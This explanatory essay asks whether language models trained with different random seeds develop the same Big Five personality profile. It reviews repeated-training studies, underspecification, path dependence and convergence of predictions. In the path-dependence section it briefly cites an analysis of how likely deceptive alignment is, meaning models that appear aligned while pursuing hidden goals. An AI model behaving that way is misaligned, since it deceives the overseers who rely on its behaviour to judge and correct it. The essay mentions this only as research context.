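# Do Language Models Trained from Different Random Seeds Develop the Same Personality Profile?

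## Training runs, random seeds and personality profiles

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights start at random values, and the training texts arrive in a shuffled order. The computer derives both the starting values and the order from one number, the random seed. Two training runs that use the same data and differ only in their seed therefore produce models with different weights. These models can still behave very similarly, but nobody has yet established whether they would get the same results on a personality test.

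Suppose a laboratory trains two assistants, A and B, on the same data with the same settings but different seeds, and a researcher gives both the same questionnaire. A scores 3.9 out of 5 for extraversion and B scores 3.5. The seed may have made A more outgoing, or A's score may vary by that much when the test is repeated. Whether a gap of 0.4 is large also depends on how much assistants from rival companies typically differ. It is large compared with a typical difference of half a point, but small compared with one of two points.

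Companies have a practical reason to care whether retraining a model reproduces its personality. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users protested so strongly that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within about 24 hours. Lambert uses the episode in *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture from a course on training language models, to show how attached people become to a model's personality. A company can preserve a personality by keeping the old weights, but if it has to train the model again, it recovers the personality only to the extent that the training procedure, rather than the seed, determines it.

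### What a seed changes

A training run is one complete execution of a training procedure and produces one model. Its recipe is everything about the run except the seed: the data, the architecture (the layout of the network), the objective and the settings. A and B are two runs of the same recipe.

A training run begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the first half of an angry letter, it will write an angry second half. According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a base model has no default personality and imitates the author of the text it is given.

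Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that plays one character most of the time. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores may be based on people's comparisons between answers, because many goals are easy for people to judge but hard to write as an exact formula. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* includes this motive. Some developers add character training to shape the model's traits and manner.

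The seed affects different things at each stage of training. In pretraining, it sets the initial weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (2025), a collection of repeated pretraining runs, varies both. Supervised fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so the seed no longer sets them. In the speech-model experiments of *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), the seed affected only the order of the data and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each training step. Many developers use less compute by freezing the model and training a small add-on called an adapter, which has its own random starting values. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a competition entry, kept the training examples fixed and used a new seed to change the adapter's starting values, the data order and dropout.

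Reinforcement learning adds a more consequential source of chance, because the model learns from answers that it samples at random. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training favours those that score above the group average. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that the learning signal depends on differences in reward among the sampled answers. The signal weakens when most of the samples agree. A new seed changes the samples and their rewards, so the model learns something different from the same prompt.

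### From questionnaire to profile

Psychologists commonly describe personality by five broad traits, called the Big Five. These are openness (curiosity and a taste for the new), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (a tendency toward worry and low mood). Some researchers reverse the neuroticism scale and call it emotional stability, as in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025).

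A Big Five questionnaire is a list of short statements, called items, several for each trait. The respondent rates each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On some items agreement points to a low level of the trait. Psychologists call these reverse-keyed, and score them by subtracting the answer from 6, so that a 2 becomes a 4. The trait score is the average over the trait's items. Here is how it works for four extraversion items, invented for illustration:

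| Item | Keying | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I enjoy meeting new people. | normal | 4 | 4 |
| I am usually the first to start a conversation. | normal | 5 | 5 |
| I keep quiet among strangers. | reverse | 2 | 4 |
| Long conversations tire me. | reverse | 3 | 3 |

The four scores add up to 16, which gives an extraversion score of 4.0. Reverse-keyed items offer some protection against response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of the item. For example, a respondent who answered 4 to all four items would get a neutral score of 3.0.

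Repeating the calculation for all five traits gives five numbers, which make up the model's profile. Real questionnaires are longer than the example. The one in *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models* (2022) has 50 items, ten for each trait. With ten items, changing one answer by one step changes the trait score by 0.1, so the gap of 0.4 between A and B would equal four such changes.

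To test a chat model, a researcher prompts it with a questionnaire item and the rating scale and asks for a number. *PsyAgent* (2026) sends each item of a 120-item questionnaire in a separate call to the model. A model draws its answers at random from a range of likely ones, so a careful tester asks each question more than once. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) puts each of the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory, a widely used questionnaire, to its models ten times. It also has the models play 100 personas, which suits a study of role-play. A researcher who wants the assistant's own profile leaves out the persona and supplies only the test questions, the condition that *BIG5-CHAT* (2024) labels "direct".

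The "100 independent runs" in *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) are 100 administrations of a test to the same finished model, without retraining. In *PsyAgent*, the seed of a run controls only which target profiles the researchers sample. Neither kind of repetition shows what a new training seed would do, but repeated testing does give a sense of the noise. Over the 100 administrations, the agreeableness score on the Big Five Inventory had a variance of 1.68 for DeepSeek and 9.28 for the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B. These scores must be summed answers, because a score between 1 and 5 cannot have a variance above 4. The Llama model's standard deviation is therefore about three points on the sum, or roughly 0.3 on the averaged score if the scale has about ten items. With a model like that, a single test of A and a single test of B could differ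 by 0.4 through sampling alone.

The stage of training at which a model is tested also matters. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) reports scores on two Big Five questionnaires for base models and models with post-training. The scores of the base version of Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM hardly varied, with the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles coinciding within each trait of the Big Five Inventory. Llama 2 and Mixtral models with instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, scored higher on the four socially desirable traits and lower on neuroticism. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a similar shift after post-training, towards openness and agreeableness and away from neuroticism, with less variability. If post-training sets much of an assistant's profile, repeating pretraining alone with new seeds would answer only part of the question about A and B.

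### Roon's claim and a reply

The question became topical when an OpenAI developer who posts on X as Roon said that rerunning reinforcement learning on the same dataset with a new seed can produce a model with a slightly different personality. *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated*, a short news report in The Decoder, adds that OpenAI tries to limit such drift because users grow attached to a model's quirks.

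This testimony deserves some weight, since a developer inside a leading laboratory can see repeated training runs that outsiders never see. But the developer did not say how many runs the remark was based on, report any test, or explain how large a difference "slightly" meant. Someone who chats with two models and finds one a little warmer may have noticed an effect of the seed, or the difference may have come from how the two conversations went.

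Roon's remark soon came up in the comments under *varieties of doom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Commenters were disputing the convergent representation hypothesis, the idea that separately trained networks come to represent the world in similar ways. One commenter cited Roon as a counterexample and added that the supporting research used models with fewer than a billion parameters. The reply was that pretraining and reinforcement learning are different kinds of process. Pretraining fits every run to the same giant dataset, which pulls the runs towards the same result. In reinforcement learning the model trains on its own random samples, so a habit that happens to earn reward early becomes more frequent, earns more reward, and can become fixed before the model has tried the alternatives. A commenter also noted that developers now use a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement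 learning, so convergence in pretraining would have less effect on the finished assistant.

The reply is also testimony, or more exactly an argument from how the methods work, and is not based on measurements of personality. It gives a plausible reason why runs might diverge but does not show by how much. Post-training can also make models more alike. *Open Character Training* (2025) gave three different models the same character training and ranked the traits each one preferred to express. The average correlation between the models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after. According to Lambert, who took part in the work, the training used pairs of preferred and rejected answers together with synthetic introspective text. This method differs considerably from reinforcement learning on a model's own samples, so the result does not refute the forum reply, but it is evidence against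 a general rule that later training stages make personalities diverge.

### The state of the direct evidence

The direct test would be to train a model from scratch many times with the same recipe and give every resulting model the same personality inventory. No published study appears to have done this. The evidence is indirect, and most of it comes from studies that either trained models repeatedly with one recipe or gave models personality inventories, but not both.

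*PolyPythias* provides fifty training runs by adding nine new seeds at each of five model sizes to the five existing runs. The researchers compared the runs on task performance, linguistic representations and the phases of training, but not on personality. A first attempt at that comparison could use these models as they stand. The largest has only 410 million parameters, but the 2022 study with the 50-item questionnaire included BERT-base, which is smaller, as one of its two models. Its researchers reworded the items as sentences for the model to complete. However, the *PolyPythias* models are base models, which have no settled character of their own.

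Cost explains part of the gap. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the original models, estimated that training with 25 seeds would take about $10 million of computing, and trained one copy of each model instead. Fine-tuning is far cheaper, but single runs are common there too. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) made 30 fine-tuned variants, all with one seed, and stated that it could not estimate variance across seeds. Researchers who conclude from one run of each that recipe B does worse than recipe A are assuming that a second run of A would have returned the same score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that all its own earlier comparisons had relied on this assumption.

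Other studies give models personality tests but vary something other than the seed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gave a Big Five and "Dark Triad" test to base models that differed in their pretraining data. In *Machine individuality*, Wulff (2026) looked for stable individual differences in 74.9 million word ratings from ten openly available models, but the models have different recipes, so the seed's effect can't be separated from the effects of their other differences. Wulff also calls the evidence that models differ in stable, measurable ways "surprisingly weak", even though there is far more reason to expect differences among those models than between A and B.

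The closest thing to a demonstration of Roon's claim is Zhong (2026), *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, which Zhong calls a toy project. Zhong put one small chat model through reinforcement learning 60 times, with the same prompts in the same order, and got personas that ranged from a universe-loving mystic to a party loyalist. But Zhong used no personality inventory, and every run started from the same finished model. The model also chose its own rewards, from 0 to 9, with no criteria to follow. A company's reinforcement learning rewards every run by the same outside standard, but Zhong's runs had no such standard to keep their personas similar.

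## What convergence across runs would mean

A training recipe determines how likely each personality profile is across the models that different seeds could produce. If the laboratory behind A and B could run its recipe a thousand times with different seeds, it could plot the extraversion scores as a histogram with a centre, a spread and a shape. Convergence is a claim about the spread and the shape, but with only two runs, the laboratory can estimate the spread very roughly and can't infer the shape.

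Let θ(R, s) be the true score, on one trait, of the model that recipe R produces with seed s. "True" means free of response bias and of measurement error, which is the variation that comes from sampled answers, the choice of items and the wording of prompts. If we fix R and draw s at random, the variance of θ is the run variance. A recipe converges on a trait when the scores across seeds form a single cluster and the run variance is small. It can converge on one trait but not another, so A and B might match closely in agreeableness and still differ in openness.

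### A yardstick for the spread

Like the gap between A and B, a run variance is large or small only in comparison with the differences between recipes. To measure these, average each recipe's true scores over many seeds and take the variance of the averages. This is the recipe variance, and the averaging keeps the seed's contribution out of it. The two combine in a ratio:

run variance / (run variance + recipe variance)

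The ratio is near 0 when the recipe accounts for almost all the differences among models, and near 1 when the seed does. Here are two traits with invented numbers:

| | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Run variance | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Recipe variance | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Ratio | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Typical gap between two runs of one recipe | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Typical gap between models from two recipes | 0.89 | 0.32 |

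The typical gap is the root-mean-square difference, the square root of twice the relevant variance. Changing the seed moves both traits by the same amount, but a retrained model keeps most of what distinguishes its extraversion from that of other assistants and loses most of what distinguishes its agreeableness. If every recipe had two runs, the expected correlation between the first runs' scores and the second runs' scores would be one minus the ratio, which is 0.90 for extraversion and 0.20 for agreeableness.

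The ratio depends on which recipes are compared. Adding a few eccentric role-play models would raise the recipe variance and lower the ratio, even though the effect of the seed would not change. The ratio can also be high when the difference between runs is too small for any user to notice, as may be the case for agreeableness here. The run variance should therefore be reported alongside the ratio.

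D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) made a comparison of this kind in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, using ranges instead of variances. They pretrained the language model BERT five times with different seeds and scored each copy on StereoSet, which tests how far a model favours stereotyped completions over other sensible ones. The overall scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the range across the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, architecture and training data.

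### Four hypotheses about the distribution

Distributions with the same variance can have quite different shapes. If half the runs scored 3.2 and the other half 3.8, the variance would be 0.09, the same as for a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. Both have a mean of 3.5, but in the first case no run scores 3.5. The two shapes suggest different things about training.

Training may pull every run towards the same personality profile, called an attractor. There may instead be several attractors, with chance events early in training determining which one each run approaches. The training objective may also leave a trait unconstrained, so that each run keeps whatever level it drifted to. Finally, the runs may differ without the test detecting it, for instance because every model answers 4 to every question.

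| Hypothesis | Scores across seeds | As training continues | After a small disturbance | On a different test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attractor | One narrow cluster | Runs from different starts draw together | The run returns | The cluster remains |
| Several attractors | Separate clusters | Runs settle into their own cluster | The run returns to its own cluster | The clusters remain |
| Unconstrained trait | Wide, smooth spread | The spread persists or grows | The run stays where the disturbance left it | The spread remains |
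| Convergence made by the test | One narrow cluster | Scores stay put even if behaviour changes | Scores stay put even if behaviour changes | The cluster may break up |

The variance ratio does not reliably reveal the fourth case. If all models share the same response bias, the measured run variance and recipe variance both shrink, and the ratio becomes unstable. The ratio is more misleading if each recipe has its own response bias, shared by all its runs. Runs of the same recipe then agree with each other and differ from runs of other recipes, just as they would if the recipe determined personality.

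### How to recognise an attractor

A narrow cluster is not enough to establish an attractor. Fine-tuned models that start from the same base model and train only briefly will resemble each other because none of them has moved far. A simple model of a trait score during training helps to separate the cases:

x(t+1) = x(t) + k·(m − x(t)) + noise

Here x is the score, m is the attractor's score, and k is the fraction of the remaining gap that each stretch of training closes. This is only an illustration, because real training changes weights and affects scores indirectly. With k = 0.1, a run that starts one point away from m is on average 0.35 points away after ten stretches and 0.005 after fifty. Runs still differ somewhat because noise keeps moving them away from the attractor. If the noise has variance v in each stretch, the variance among runs levels off at about 5.3v. With no attractor,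 k is 0 and the variance keeps growing, reaching 100v after a hundred stretches.

The first sign of an attractor is that runs from different starting points become more similar as training continues. Fine-tuning runs that share a base model start with the same profile, so they can only diverge at first, whether or not there is an attractor. To test for one, a researcher would have to start the runs from deliberately different profiles or check whether the divergence levels off.

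A second sign of convergence is that a run returns to the same profile after a small disturbance. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) describes a test for this in a case with two attractors. If a model's weights are moved slightly towards the other solution, further training should reverse the change. If they are moved far enough, the model should settle in the other solution instead. An unconstrained trait would show neither effect, since it would keep whatever change the researcher had made.

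The third sign is that the starting weights do not predict the final profile. A researcher could test this by training pairs of runs from the same starting weights but with different data orders. If there is one attractor, the two runs in a pair should end up no more alike than runs with different starting weights. If they do end up more alike, the starting weights affected the final profile, either because they led the runs to one of several attractors or because training did not remove their influence.

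### Underspecification

Underspecification is a general reason to expect unconstrained traits. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that perform about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Nothing in the procedure favors one of these models, so arbitrary details such as the seed determine which one it returns. The models may behave differently on other kinds of data.

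Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, case counts determine only the growth rate, which equals the transmission rate minus 1/D, where D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a rate of 0.4 with five days, so both fit the early data equally well. But in the standard model, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 30% in the first case and about 15% in the second.

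To look for the same thing in neural networks, the researchers retrained models with new seeds, confirmed that they did equally well on ordinary test data, and then gave them "stress tests" on which the training data did not determine how they would behave. Across fifty image classifiers, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones.

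The language experiment comes closer to personality. The researchers fine-tuned each of the five BERT copies 20 times, giving 100 models for each task. On one task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test measured how strongly a model's tendency to link professions with men or women correlated with US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work comparing different types of model had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55, so changing only the seed produced about as much variation as changing the type of model. A model's accuracy barely predicted how much it relied on gender, with a rank correlation of 0.08.

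Personality items may lie outside the training distribution in much the same way. Post-training mostly rewards good answers to users' requests. It seldom involves rating statements like "I keep quiet among strangers" from 1 to 5, and a model that would answer 2 may earn as much reward as one that would answer 4. But raters who prefer friendly answers unintentionally push models somewhat toward agreeableness, and character training targets traits directly. Pretraining text also contains many questionnaires, though they don't determine how a particular assistant should answer. If this reasoning is right, runs will converge more closely on traits that affect the reward than on other traits.

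### A preference measured across 100 seeds

No one has plotted such a distribution for an assistant's personality, but there is one for a simpler preference. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) trained an agent, a neural network that takes an image of a small maze as input and chooses which way to move. In training, the goal was always a yellow line. The agent was then tested with two new objects, such as a red line and a yellow gem. It had to choose between the old shape and the old colour, and training had not determined which to choose.

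They trained 100 agents this way for 10 million steps each, changing only the seed. The seed set the initial weights and also which mazes the agent trained on, so it affected somewhat more than the order of a fixed dataset. Each agent then faced the same 1,000 new mazes, and they recorded how often it reached each object first. To check its competence, they also recorded how many steps it took. A trained agent needs about 4 steps and a random one about 96. Because an agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, they counted 80% as a full preference.

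Most of the agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, and several had no preference. When the same agents had to choose between the yellow gem and a *green* line, many chose the line, while others still chose the gem, and most remained competent. A researcher who had run only the first test would have concluded that the agents largely converge. A personality questionnaire carries the same risk, because runs that agree on its items may disagree on items it leaves out.

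The explanation seems to be how the agents see colour. They receive the image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both red and green, so an agent can learn to find the yellow line through either channel, and training rewards both equally. Agents that rely on green go for a green line, and agents that rely on red go for the yellow gem. The researchers also trained 100 new agents against plain black backgrounds and had them choose between a red and a green line. The agents split about evenly, but many had no strong preference, so their preferences look more like a wide spread than two distinct clusters. An agent's preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variance in its choice between the red line and the yellow gem.

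A study can also miss rare outcomes. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. If one run in 500 behaves oddly, a study with 100 runs has only an 18% chance of including an odd one.

These agents started from random weights and learned one narrow task, whereas assistants start from a pretrained model and train on many kinds of requests, so we can infer little about assistants from the size of the spread. The mechanism may well carry over, in which two solutions fit the reward equally well and the seed determines which one training finds.

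### The debate on path dependence

Researchers on AI safety forums have discussed much the same issue as "path dependence", the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) analysed worlds of high and low path dependence separately because the evidence did not settle which one we live in. Hebbar and Hubinger then broke the idea into parts, among them variance across seeds, the existence of distinct clusters, and whether the final model can be predicted from one halfway through training. They guessed that these are correlated but said they had no proof.

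One commenter was willing to bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures because results replicate so well. Another thought it would vary by training process, and pointed to reinforcement learning papers in which new seeds often give quite different results. The second commenter also noted that low path dependence is very hard to establish, because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs. The maze agents support this point. Convergence on a personality profile is a more modest claim and easier to test, since it concerns only a few traits.

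*Speculation on Path-Dependance in Large Language Models* (2023) guessed that path dependence is low to moderate in pretraining and moderate to high in reinforcement learning. It based the second guess on the same feedback loop as in the reply to Roon, using British spelling as an example of a habit that happens to earn reward early. The author had never trained a language model and spent less than a day on the question, so the post is best read as a source of hypotheses.

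Kirk (2023), in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, tried to get further by using evidence about weights. Take two trained models with weights θ_A and θ_B, and mix them:

θ_α = α·θ_A + (1 − α)·θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

Two models are linearly connected if the mixed models have no higher loss (training error) than the originals for any α. They can then be pictured in the same basin of a landscape whose height is the loss. If the loss rises between them, a barrier separates them. Kirk argued that linearly connected models work in similar ways and so behave similarly on unfamiliar data. Fine-tuned copies of BERT are often disconnected, while copies of RoBERTa, a similar model with much longer pretraining, are connected on Kirk's reading. Kirk inferred that long pretraining makes fine-tuning path-independent. The largest language models of the time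 had seen their data only once and were far from fully trained, so fine-tuning them should give different results with different seeds.

Connection between two models is some evidence that they behave similarly, but not a guarantee. Kirk relied partly on *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022), which conjectures that two models that are *not* linearly connected must rely on different features of the input, such as an object's shape or its background. This does not imply that connected models rely on the same features, and the paper states that its claims allow for connected models that do not. Lubana and colleagues regard such cases as mainly theoretical, and the connected image classifiers in their fine-tuning experiments did respond alike, at least for the features they tested.

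The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa also has a problem. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found no clear clusters among the RoBERTa models, but it found barriers about as large as those among the BERT models, so it did not show that the RoBERTa models were connected. Kirk also cited other experiments in which fine-tuned RoBERTa and T5 models were connected, but considered one of those papers less convincing because each of its experiments used only one pair of models.

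The BERT results are the best evidence in this debate for several attractors. Juneja and colleagues examined 100 copies that were fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The copies fell into two basins, one with 88 models and one with 12. In a similar experiment on recognising duplicate questions, models near the middle of a basin moved closer to its centre as training went on, while some near the edge of the smaller basin drifted towards the larger one. This is how runs with two attractors should behave, although the researchers did not disturb any run to see whether it would return.

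Accuracy on the ordinary test was almost the same in both basins, at 84.4% and 83.9%. The researchers also used a harder test, with pairs such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", which use the same words although neither implies the other. The larger basin averaged 30.1% on this test and the smaller one 9.6%, but models within the larger basin also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. These figures imply that the split into basins accounts for only about 29% of the variance on the harder test, and differences between models in the same basin account for the rest. Finding A and B in the same basin would therefore not show that they have the same personality.

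## How alike pretraining makes models from different seeds

The BERT copies that fell into two basins all started from the same pretrained model, so they show only how chance affects fine-tuning. To see how it affects pretraining, researchers have to pretrain again from new random weights, as several groups have done with fairly small models. Their results suggest that pretraining makes the predictions of different runs more alike, especially in larger models, but that each run still differs somewhat because of its seed.

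### Suites of repeated pretraining runs

For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues pretrained BERT 25 times, each time with new initial weights and a new data order. Most research on BERT had relied on the single copy that Google released, so nobody knew which findings would hold for other copies. On most language tasks, Google's copy scored within the range of the 25 new models, but it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than them at reading comprehension. Small differences in the training setup may explain part of these gaps.

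BERT fills in missing words, whereas chat assistants are built on models that predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. *PolyPythias* trained fifty models of this second type, ten each at 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps. The researchers saved the weights at 154 points in each run, called checkpoints, so others can compare the runs throughout training. Suites of larger models have fewer seeds or are harder to obtain. DataDecide has models with a billion parameters, but only three seeds for each of its 25 data recipes. Another group trained ten copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but had not released the checkpoints when *PolyPythias* appeared.

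At each size, the *PolyPythias* runs mostly reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Their individual answers agreed less well. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If each question on a test has four equally popular answers, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Part of the disagreement probably comes from these small models' limited knowledge, since two models that are both guessing will often choose different answers.

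Agreement was higher early in training, reaching about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models were just beginning to give non-random answers. The researchers suspect that all the runs were choosing the same wrong answer by default. If so, the test itself produced the agreement, and a personality questionnaire could do the same with models too weak to follow it.

Two of the fifty runs, both with 410 million parameters, were outliers whose training loss jumped suddenly and whose final accuracy was unusually low. The researchers summarised the weights at every checkpoint with simple statistics and sorted the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order, while the outliers skipped one and later fell back to an earlier one. They departed from the usual sequence long before their accuracy dropped. A company would probably notice a jump in the loss and repair or restart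 the run, so released models may vary less than the models in a research suite.

### How predictions converge and diverge

If a model could fit the distribution of its training text perfectly, every run would end up with the same predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how close real runs come to this. They defined convergence in a context c, meaning the text so far, as

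conv(c) = −E[KL(p_A ‖ p_B)], where KL(p_A ‖ p_B) = Σ p_A(w) · log(p_A(w) / p_B(w))

p_A(w) and p_B(w) are the probabilities that two runs assign to w as the next token. The sum covers every possible token, and E is the average over pairs of runs. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Convergence is 0 when the runs make identical predictions and becomes more negative as their predictions differ more. Averaging it over many contexts gives the expected convergence.

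Suppose that in the training text "My neighbour is very" continues with "kind" half the time and "shy" half the time. Here are invented predictions from two runs at two points in training, with natural logarithms:

| | A: kind / shy | B: kind / shy | Loss of each model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Later | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.34 |

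Both models have improved in loss, but they have become less alike, because they made the same kind of error at first and now make opposite errors.

Something similar happens in real training. Fehlauer and colleagues took five of the ten *PolyPythias* seeds at each size and compared their predictions on 4,662 tokens of text held back from training. They found four phases:

| Phase | Steps | Tokens read by the end | Predictions |
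|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | 34 million | Almost the same probability for every token |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | 0.5 billion | Match how common each token is, whatever the context |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | 4 billion | Begin to depend on context, differently in each run |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onwards | 300 billion | Grow more alike again, at least in larger models |

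The loss fell throughout, even while the runs moved apart. The runs began to reconverge at about the time the models formed induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. The researchers suggest that induction heads may stabilise training, but so far the only evidence is that the two events coincide. A grammar test gave a broadly similar pattern. The MultiBERTs also diverged and then slowly reconverged, but they have no checkpoints from early enough to show the first two phases.

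Larger models reconverged faster. The smallest hardly reconverged, and finished about as far apart as they had started. A likely explanation is that a small model can't fit the text closely, and each run approximates it differently. A shortage of data can't explain the result, because all sizes were trained on the same text, which gave the 14-million-parameter models about 21,000 tokens per parameter and the 410-million-parameter models about 730.

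Model size also affects how similar the runs are internally. Attention is the mechanism that controls how much each earlier token influences a prediction. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared each *PolyPythias* run's attention pattern with the average of the other nine runs of its size. Agreement was 0.78 at 14 million parameters, 0.95 at 160 million and 0.94 at 410 million, where 1 is a perfect match. But small models can share a broad organisation too. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) mapped how the parts of a 3-million-parameter model respond to different kinds of token, and four seeds gave very similar maps.

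The reconvergence of the larger models is some evidence that training leads runs with different seeds toward similar next-token predictions, which the training text determines. Runs could converge in this way and still differ in personality, because the text does less to determine how they respond to unfamiliar prompts.

### Rare words and trait words

Agreement between runs varies widely around the average, depending on the word. Fehlauer and colleagues grouped positions in the text by the token that actually came next. The runs agreed most before common tokens and before function words such as "the", "she" and "of". They agreed less before nouns, verbs and adjectives, and least before rare tokens. Before rare tokens, trained models agreed even less than untrained ones, which agree only because they give every token nearly the same probability.

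Function words are also common, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effects of word class and frequency. With word class held constant, each unit increase in the logarithm of a token's frequency raised convergence by about 0.05 from about step 256 onward.

A likely reason is that the training data contains "of" in millions of sentences but a rare word in only a few. What a model learns about the rare word then depends more on when those sentences come up and what it has already learned. Grammar also narrows the choice of function words more than the choice of adjectives. In one sample, convergence was −0.01 before "ptions", which completes a word whose beginning leaves few possible endings. It was about −0.41 before "visual" and "virtual", near the middle of the range, and −2.87 before the fragment "LEY".

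Many words for personality traits, such as "talkative", "anxious" and "methodical", are fairly uncommon adjectives. Runs therefore probably differ more than usual in the probability they assign to such a word coming next. If two base models continue the same story, one may describe the narrator as anxious and the other as cheerful. But Fehlauer and colleagues grouped all adjectives together, and their sample was too small to show much about individual trait words.

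The finding also doesn't transfer directly to questionnaires, where the model has to interpret a word like "anxious" but doesn't have to predict it. The way models represent meaning may be more stable across seeds. *PolyPythias* used small classifiers, called probes, to read linguistic information from the models' internal activity, and found that models from different seeds represented this information similarly, from parts of speech to the sentiment of a sentence. Two runs could therefore describe people differently in free text but rate the same statements alike.

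### Telling models apart by their writing

Differences in next-token probabilities also affect the text that models write. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) tested whether a classifier could tell which model had written a text. Their main comparison used three one-billion-parameter base models that were trained on the same 100 billion tokens and differed only in their seed. The models were given the first 50 characters of each of a million web pages and continued them for up to 512 tokens.

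They then trained two classifiers on the results. One used only how often each token appeared, while the other was a neural network that read the whole text. Guessing among three models would be right 33.3% of the time. The researchers repeated the test on models that differed in other ways, which gives a yardstick for the effect of the seed:

| What differed | Chance | Token counts | Neural classifier | Neural classifier, from chance (0%) to perfect (100%) |
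|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six public model families | 16.7% | 49.2% | 85.0% | 82% |
| Model size | 33.3% | 39.0% | 55.6% | 33% |
| Learning rate | 33.3% | 39.4% | 49.4% | 24% |
| Initial weights and data order | 33.3% | 44.5% | 46.1% | 19% |
| Initial weights only | 33.3% | 38.0% | 39.9% | 10% |

The last column rescales the accuracies because the six families have a different chance level. On this scale, models with different seeds are much harder to tell apart than models from different developers. When token counts are used to tell models apart, however, changing the seed made them easier to distinguish than a tenfold change in the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. This seems to be mainly due to the order of the data, since varying it alone gave about the same token-count accuracy as varying both the order and the initial weights.

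The classifier picks the right model from a single text only 46% of the time, but if its errors are evenly split between the other two models, a majority vote over 100 texts would be right about 98% of the time. So the three models do write differently, even if a reader would struggle to notice. Suzuki and colleagues think the differences lie mostly in word frequencies and are unlikely to matter much in practice. For the six public families, the most distinctive tokens included heading marks, bullet points and words such as "Category", which have little to do with personality.

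The researchers also trained models on a trillion tokens and ran the neural classifier at six points during training. Its accuracy declined towards chance, both when only the data order varied and when only the initial weights did. This decline fits the slow reconvergence that Fehlauer and colleagues saw, and extends it to larger models. The fingerprints may not fade completely in an assistant, however, because models trained on 100 billion tokens remained distinguishable after supervised fine-tuning.

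### Traces of the starting weights

The seed has a more lasting effect inside the network. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random strings of tokens to untrained networks. An unbiased network would predict each of its roughly 50,000 tokens about equally often. One network with 1.2 billion parameters predicted the same token for 10% of the strings, and changing the seed changed which token it predicted most often.

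The bias comes from activation functions, which let positive values through and block or shrink negative ones. The remaining signals are mostly positive, so even unrelated inputs produce internal activity that points partly in the same direction. The initial weights determine this direction, and the model gives higher probability to tokens that lie along it.
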